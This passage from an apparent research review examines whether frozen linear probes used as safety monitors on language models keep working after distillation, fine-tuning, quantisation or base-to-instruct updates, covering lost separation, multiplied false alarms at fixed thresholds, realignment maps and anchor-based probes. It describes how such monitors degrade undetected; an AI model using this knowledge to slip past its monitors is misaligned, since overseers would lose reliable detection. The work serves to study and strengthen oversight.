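| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 91% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruct | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 95% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruct | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 96% | 99% |

The frozen probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from OR-Bench, a separate benchmark of needless refusals.

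Tsatsos concludes that the turn and the change in AUC have no clear relation. There is a hint of one on XSTest, where larger turns went with slightly worse results (rank correlation −0.83 across the eight successors). But most of the changes are smaller than their uncertainty, and on OR-Bench the correlation is only −0.07.

The probes lost so little partly because the classes were easier to separate in every successor than in its base model. On the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, the frozen probe kept only 88 per cent of the separation that a refitted probe could reach, but that achievable separation was larger than in the base model, and the frozen probe's AUC rose.

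The distilled models also kept more separation than cos θ predicts, 88 to 98 per cent instead of 82 to 86. The evidence is weak, since only one of the four differences is clearly larger than its uncertainty, and the instruction-tuned models show no consistent pattern. The effect is still plausible, because a probe's score depends only on the component of the activation along the probe's weights, so movement perpendicular to them doesn't change the score.

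Suppose the classes are 2 units apart along the probe's direction, with a standard deviation of 1. Training then adds a difference of 1.2 units along a perpendicular direction. The difference in means turns by 31 degrees, but the frozen probe's scores don't change, and its AUC stays at 0.92. How much a refit would gain depends on the noise in the new direction. If the standard deviation there is 6, the best possible separation rises only from 2 to 2.01 standard deviations, so the frozen probe keeps over 99 per cent of it. If the standard deviation there is 0.2, the best possible separation is 6.3, and the frozen probe keeps 32 per cent. The angle is the same in both cases, but cos θ gives the wrong fraction each time because the noise differs between the two directions.

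The size of the turns isn't specific to harmfulness. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Most came from splitting the prompt groups arbitrarily in half. Under distillation, the harm direction turned slightly further than all the directions from these arbitrary splits in three model families and slightly less in the fourth, by margins of about 0.01 in cosine. The direction for prompt length turned further than the harm direction in every family. A rotation of the whole space would produce this pattern, but so would other broad changes.

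Sampling noise doesn't account for the turns either. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) argues that a cosine between two estimated directions can't be interpreted without its noise floor. Tsatsos corrected for the noise by splitting the prompts into random halves, and the correction changed the cosines by no more than 0.03. The choice of units mattered far more. In raw activations, the turn for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B ranged from 8 to 51 degrees depending on which prompts were left out, because a few very large coordinates dominated the cosine.

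Some of the stability may come from the prompts' wording, which is the same for every model. On XSTest, the best classifier given only the text reached an AUC of 0.728, well below the base-model probes. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640, while the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. A probe that partly detects alarming words could keep working after an update that changed how the model represents harm.

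### Larger losses after smaller updates

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports a much less reassuring result. Duan trained probes for four concepts on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then froze the probes and tested them on updated versions of the models. Some updates quantised the model, which means storing its weights or activations with fewer bits. Others added LoRA adapters trained for general instruction following, safety or privacy. The tests covered six layers and five versions of each probe, for 2,520 comparisons in total. Duan calls a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 a big drop and an AUC below 0.70 an operational failure.

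| Update | Comparisons | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| The same LoRA adapters merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The number of comparisons makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because merging an adapter into the weights changes almost nothing and the five versions of each probe share most of their training data. The fine-tuning results come from four adapters per model. But the difference between fine-tuning and quantisation is large and appears in both models.

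The information was still there after fine-tuning. In 42 comparisons, a refitted probe recovered a median of 98 per cent of the AUC that the frozen probe had lost.

The results also differed widely between concepts. The last column below converts the median AUCs into separations with the formula above, so it is approximate.

| Concept | Median AUC before | Median change | Big drops | Separation lost |
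|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 31% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 12% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 12% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8% |

Harmfulness and high-stakes probes lost the same amount of separation, although their rates of big drops in AUC were 36 and 21 per cent. AUC compresses differences near 1, so a probe that starts at 0.98 has to lose more separation before its AUC falls by 0.05 than one that starts lower. Personal information probes stand out on both measures. If the clouds were round, a direction would have to turn 47 degrees to lose 31 per cent of its separation, which is further than any turn Tsatsos measured.

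Duan suggests that probes for personal information rely on fine-grained features in low-variance directions, which training displaces more easily. That would fit the perturbation bounds, because such directions usually have small gaps between neighboring singular values. But Duan didn't measure the variance along the probes, and some of the adapters were trained to remove personal information from text, which may have directly changed the features the probe detects.

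### What could reconcile the two studies

The amount of training doesn't explain the disagreement. Tsatsos's probes still worked after distillation on 800,000 samples. Bakker and Louizos (2026) fine-tuned two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on only 256 or 512 refusal examples, and the AUC of frozen probes fell by 0.05 to 0.10 (*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*).

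The test prompts don't explain it either, because Bakker and Louizos used XSTest, as Tsatsos did. Duan's refusal probes, the most stable of the four kinds, were also trained on XSTest.

The choice of layer and how the probe is fitted are better candidates. Tsatsos used the layer that worked best on the training prompts, while Duan and Bakker and Louizos pooled results from six fixed layers. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, provide direct evidence that both choices matter. They tested frozen probes on public model updates, choosing the layer and the regularisation (a penalty on large weights) by AUC on held-out prompts from the earlier model. At the chosen layers, the AUC changed by no more than 0.006. At other layers the largest drop was 0.106, and with much weaker regularisation, the default in common software, it was 0.157.

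The layer can't fully explain the result. When Tsatsos applied the old difference in means at every layer of every successor, the worst loss was 0.030. A difference in means doesn't correct for the noise in each direction, whereas a weakly regularised probe can put large weights on low-variance directions that happen to separate the training prompts. A little added noise in those directions is then enough to make the probe perform worse.

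*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports such a trade-off for probes moved from one model to another. On a truthfulness task, removing the last of the correction for within-class variation lowered the AUC on the original model from 0.932 to 0.873 but raised it on the new model from 0.813 to 0.824.

The choice of tokens may also contribute. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of plain text, while Duan used the final token of a chat-formatted prompt. When Shire and Kim switched from averaging tokens to using the last position, the AUC change for one update went from +0.003 to −0.048, although they also reselected the layer. Tsatsos's probes also came from base models, while Duan's came from models that had already been instruction-tuned. None of these studies varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

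### False alarms can multiply while the AUC stays the same

All the results so far concern ranking, but Shire and Kim also measured what happens to the threshold. They set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of benign prompts on the earlier model, then froze the probe and the threshold and applied them to the later one. The study covers 16 pairs of public checkpoints with up to 9 billion parameters, with two of the pairs tested on two datasets, for a total of 18 comparisons.

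The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, from base Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version, the rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. None of the 18 probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria. The table shows some of the results.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
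|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised to preference training | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

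(The ratios are averages over many random divisions of the benign prompts, so the first is higher than 15.12/1.01.)

Eight of the ten large increases came from updates to base models that Shire and Kim tested on plain text. Updates to models that were already instruction-tuned mostly caused smaller changes, but those tests used chat formatting, so the kind of update may not be the reason.

None of this requires any rotation. As in the toy example, if all activations shift by the same vector, every score changes by the same amount, but no direction rotates and the AUC stays the same.

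If the benign scores are normally distributed, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If every score then rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and 15 per cent of benign prompts exceed it. With an AUC of 0.917, the same shift would raise the share of harmful prompts flagged from 36 to 82 per cent, close to the 40 and 79 per cent measured for Mistral. If every score instead fell by one standard deviation, the false-positive rate would drop to 0.04 per cent and the probe would miss most harmful prompts, although the AUC would not change.

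A shift nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction can still cause false positives. Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA and measured how far the mean activation on benign prompts moved, dividing each coordinate by its earlier standard deviation. After 25 steps of safety training, the mean had shifted by 51 units, with a cosine of only 0.04 to the probe's direction. The shift along the probe was 2.1 units, about twice the typical spread of activations along a direction. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate reached 21 times its target.

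General instruction training for the same number of steps shifted the mean by 29 units, but the cosine was −0.001, and the worst layer reached only 1.6 times the target. Each result comes from a single training run. In both runs, the shift was smaller after 400 steps than after 25, so the growth rates that might describe ‖E‖ don't apply to the shared part of the displacement.

A common shift isn't always enough to explain a change in the false-positive rate. The rate moved noticeably in 22 comparisons in the study's second phase. A shift in the benign scores alone predicted the change to within a factor of 1.5 in nine of them, and including a change in the scores' spread raised this to 17. For example, if every prompt's score moves 50 per cent further from the benign mean, a 1 per cent false-positive rate becomes 6 per cent, again with no change in AUC.

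Measures computed from centred activations can't detect a common shift. Linear CKA is one such measure. It scores the similarity of two sets of activations on the same prompts, and equals 1 when they differ only by rotation and scale. For the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, linear CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer tested, yet the false-positive rate tripled. Wedin's theorem has the same limitation when applied to the centred matrix.

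Tsatsos's data show the problem too. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the benign but harmful-sounding OR-Bench prompts when applied to the base models, and the same probes flagged 38 to 68 per cent after distillation.

### Measuring and resetting the false-positive rate

The simplest check is to store the benign prompts used to set the threshold, run them through the updated model and count how many score above it. This requires no new labels because the prompts are already known to be benign.

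Shire and Kim also tried a version that computes only the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores and estimates the false-positive rate from a normal distribution. They tested it on 156 combinations of update and layer. It flagged 92 per cent of those where the rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 90 per cent of the rest. Counting the prompts above the threshold did about as well, with 94 and 89 per cent. A rule based on Duan's AUC criteria flagged only 2 per cent of the combinations where the rate had changed that much.

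A test for any change in the distribution of scores caught 97 per cent of the failures but cleared only 54 per cent of the harmless cases. Scores can change in many ways that don't affect the few prompts near the threshold.

If the false-positive rate has changed, the threshold can be reset using the same stored prompts. With 1,000 of them, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. A single reset is less precise. At a target rate of 1 per cent, only about ten of the 1,000 prompts score above the threshold, so the true rate can easily differ from the target by a third.

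Resetting the threshold fixes false alarms but can't restore lost separation between harmful and harmless prompts. After the Mistral update, the probe with its new threshold caught 35 per cent of harmful prompts on one dataset and 63 per cent on another, down from 40 and 71 per cent before the update.

The stored prompts also have to resemble the ones the probe will be used on. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* set the threshold to flag 5 per cent of benign prompts from one dataset, then applied it to the safe prompts in XSTest. A probe transferred from another model flagged 31 per cent of them, and a probe used on its own model flagged 27 per cent, so most of the error came from the change of prompts rather than the change of model. Setting the threshold on other safe XSTest prompts brought the rate back to about 5 per cent.

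Recentring the activations is riskier. Many probes subtract the mean activation of their training prompts. Replacing that mean with the mean of current traffic after an update can raise the false-positive rate, because half of the training prompts were harmful and nearly all traffic is benign. Benign prompts then move to where the midpoint between the classes used to be. If scores are normally distributed, the expected false-positive rate at an AUC of 0.917 is about nine times the target. Shire and Kim measured 5 to 10 times the target on the dataset with AUCs near that value, and more than 20 times on the other. When the new mean came from equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the rate stayed between 1.0 and 1.7 times the target.

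### Mapping new activations back to the old ones

Realignment changes the activations instead of the threshold. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models, fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the frozen probe to the mapped activations. This requires access to both models, or at least stored activations from the earlier one.

In Duan's tests, realignment repaired all 111 frozen probes that needed it. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUC or reached an AUC above 0.70, and the probes typically exceeded this standard. Probes for personal information returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, from 0.855 before the update. Realignment maps fitted on shuffled prompt pairs made the probes much worse.

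Duan fitted one map per model, update and layer, and used it for all four concepts. Maruyama and Pace left open whether a single simple map could carry every old direction over to a new model. For these small updates, a linear map largely could, at least for detection.

A map that restores the ranking can still leave the threshold in the wrong place. Shire and Kim tested two kinds of map on three groups of nine updates. With ridge regression, which can stretch and combine coordinates, the false-positive rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 for all nine updates in every group. With a Procrustes map, which can only rotate or reflect the space, it was off by that much for six, four and three of the nine. All the frozen probes already had a good AUC before realignment, so by that measure they didn't need it.

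One possible cause is that ridge regression pulls its predictions towards their mean. If the mapped benign scores had only 80 per cent of their original spread, a threshold set to flag 1 per cent of benign prompts would flag 0.2 per cent. A researcher who realigns activations therefore still needs to measure the false-positive rate afterwards.

### Coordinates relative to anchor prompts

Bakker and Louizos choose a fixed set of anchor prompts, typically 300 to 600, and describe each new prompt by the angles between its activation and those of the anchors. The probe takes these angles as input instead of the activation's original coordinates. In the main version, they join the activations from several layers into one long vector before computing the angles.

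The table shows how much AUC frozen probes lost on XSTest after the refusal training described earlier. For single-layer probes, the losses are averages over six layers.

| Probe | Loss, Qwen2.5-3B | Loss, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.080 to 0.098 | 0.048 to 0.081 |
| Angles to anchors, one layer at a time | 0.040 to 0.074 | 0.065 to 0.130 |
| Angles to anchors, six layers joined | 0.033 to 0.042 | 0.001 to 0.012 |

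Joining the layers seems to matter more than using angles, because the single-layer version did worse than ordinary probes on the larger model. The comparison did not include an ordinary probe trained on all six layers at once, which might also have been more stable.

The experiment also tests whether a rotation of the whole space caused the failures. If it did, passing the anchors through the updated model as well should cancel the rotation and keep the angles stable. Doing so roughly halved the losses of single-layer probes on Qwen2.5-7B, but it didn't consistently help the six-layer version and sometimes made it worse. Rotation may therefore explain some of the failures, but not all of them.

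Anchors also let a probe move between unrelated models, where a displacement E is meaningless because the coordinates don't correspond. Bakker and Louizos moved probes for trivia questions between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same width. Ordinary probes performed at chance after the move, while anchored probes transferred well. On two safety datasets, anchored probes moved between models reached AUCs of 0.864 and 0.836, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for anchored probes trained on the model being tested.

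Transfer can also fail without warning. Probes that predict whether a model will solve a mathematics problem scored 0.52 when transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.79. Transfer reduced recall at a 10 per cent false-positive rate more than it reduced AUC.

The method needs no labels from the new model, and moving the probe to an unrelated model takes a single pass over the anchor prompts. But the probe has to use anchor coordinates from the start, so the method doesn't work on an ordinary probe that is already deployed. Bakker and Louizos don't report the false-positive rate at a frozen threshold.

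### Predicting which probes will fail

Every check and repair above requires the updated model. Duan also tried to predict the change in AUC before testing the update. The predictor uses the type of update, the concept, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and several geometric features of the earlier model's activations.

A good predictor should beat a simple table of averages, such as the mean loss for each combination of concept and layer. Duan compared the best of several machine-learning models with the best of eight such tables, using rank correlations between predicted and actual changes.

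| Left out of training | Best table of averages | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One concept | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The predictor helps decide which probes to retest first. When only 30 per cent of the probes could be retested, choosing them by its ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives did.

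The improvement for unseen updates is probably smaller than the table's figures. When Duan left out a LoRA adapter, the merged version of the same adapter stayed in the training data, and the two cause almost identical losses. The same happened when Duan left out the whole LoRA family, because merged adapters count as a separate family. Unseen concepts and models had no such near-duplicate in the training data, and for them the improvement was 0.05 or less.

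Geometric features added little to the simpler ones. In Duan's breakdown by feature type, basic features such as the update, concept and layer gave a rank correlation of 0.669 on their own. Accuracy measures raised it to 0.681, and geometric features raised it to 0.703.

Those geometric features include the distance between the class means and the ratio of variance between classes to variance within them. These are close to the quantities that limit how far a difference in means can turn. The features don't include a singular-value gap or any estimate of ‖E‖, and neither Tsatsos, Shire and Kim nor Bakker and Louizos tested a gap as a predictor of probe failure. The gap may not help, since a logistic-regression probe isn't a singular vector. Testing it would take little extra computation, because the gap can be computed from the activations that Duan's features already require. A fair test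 would hold out each adapter together with its merged version.
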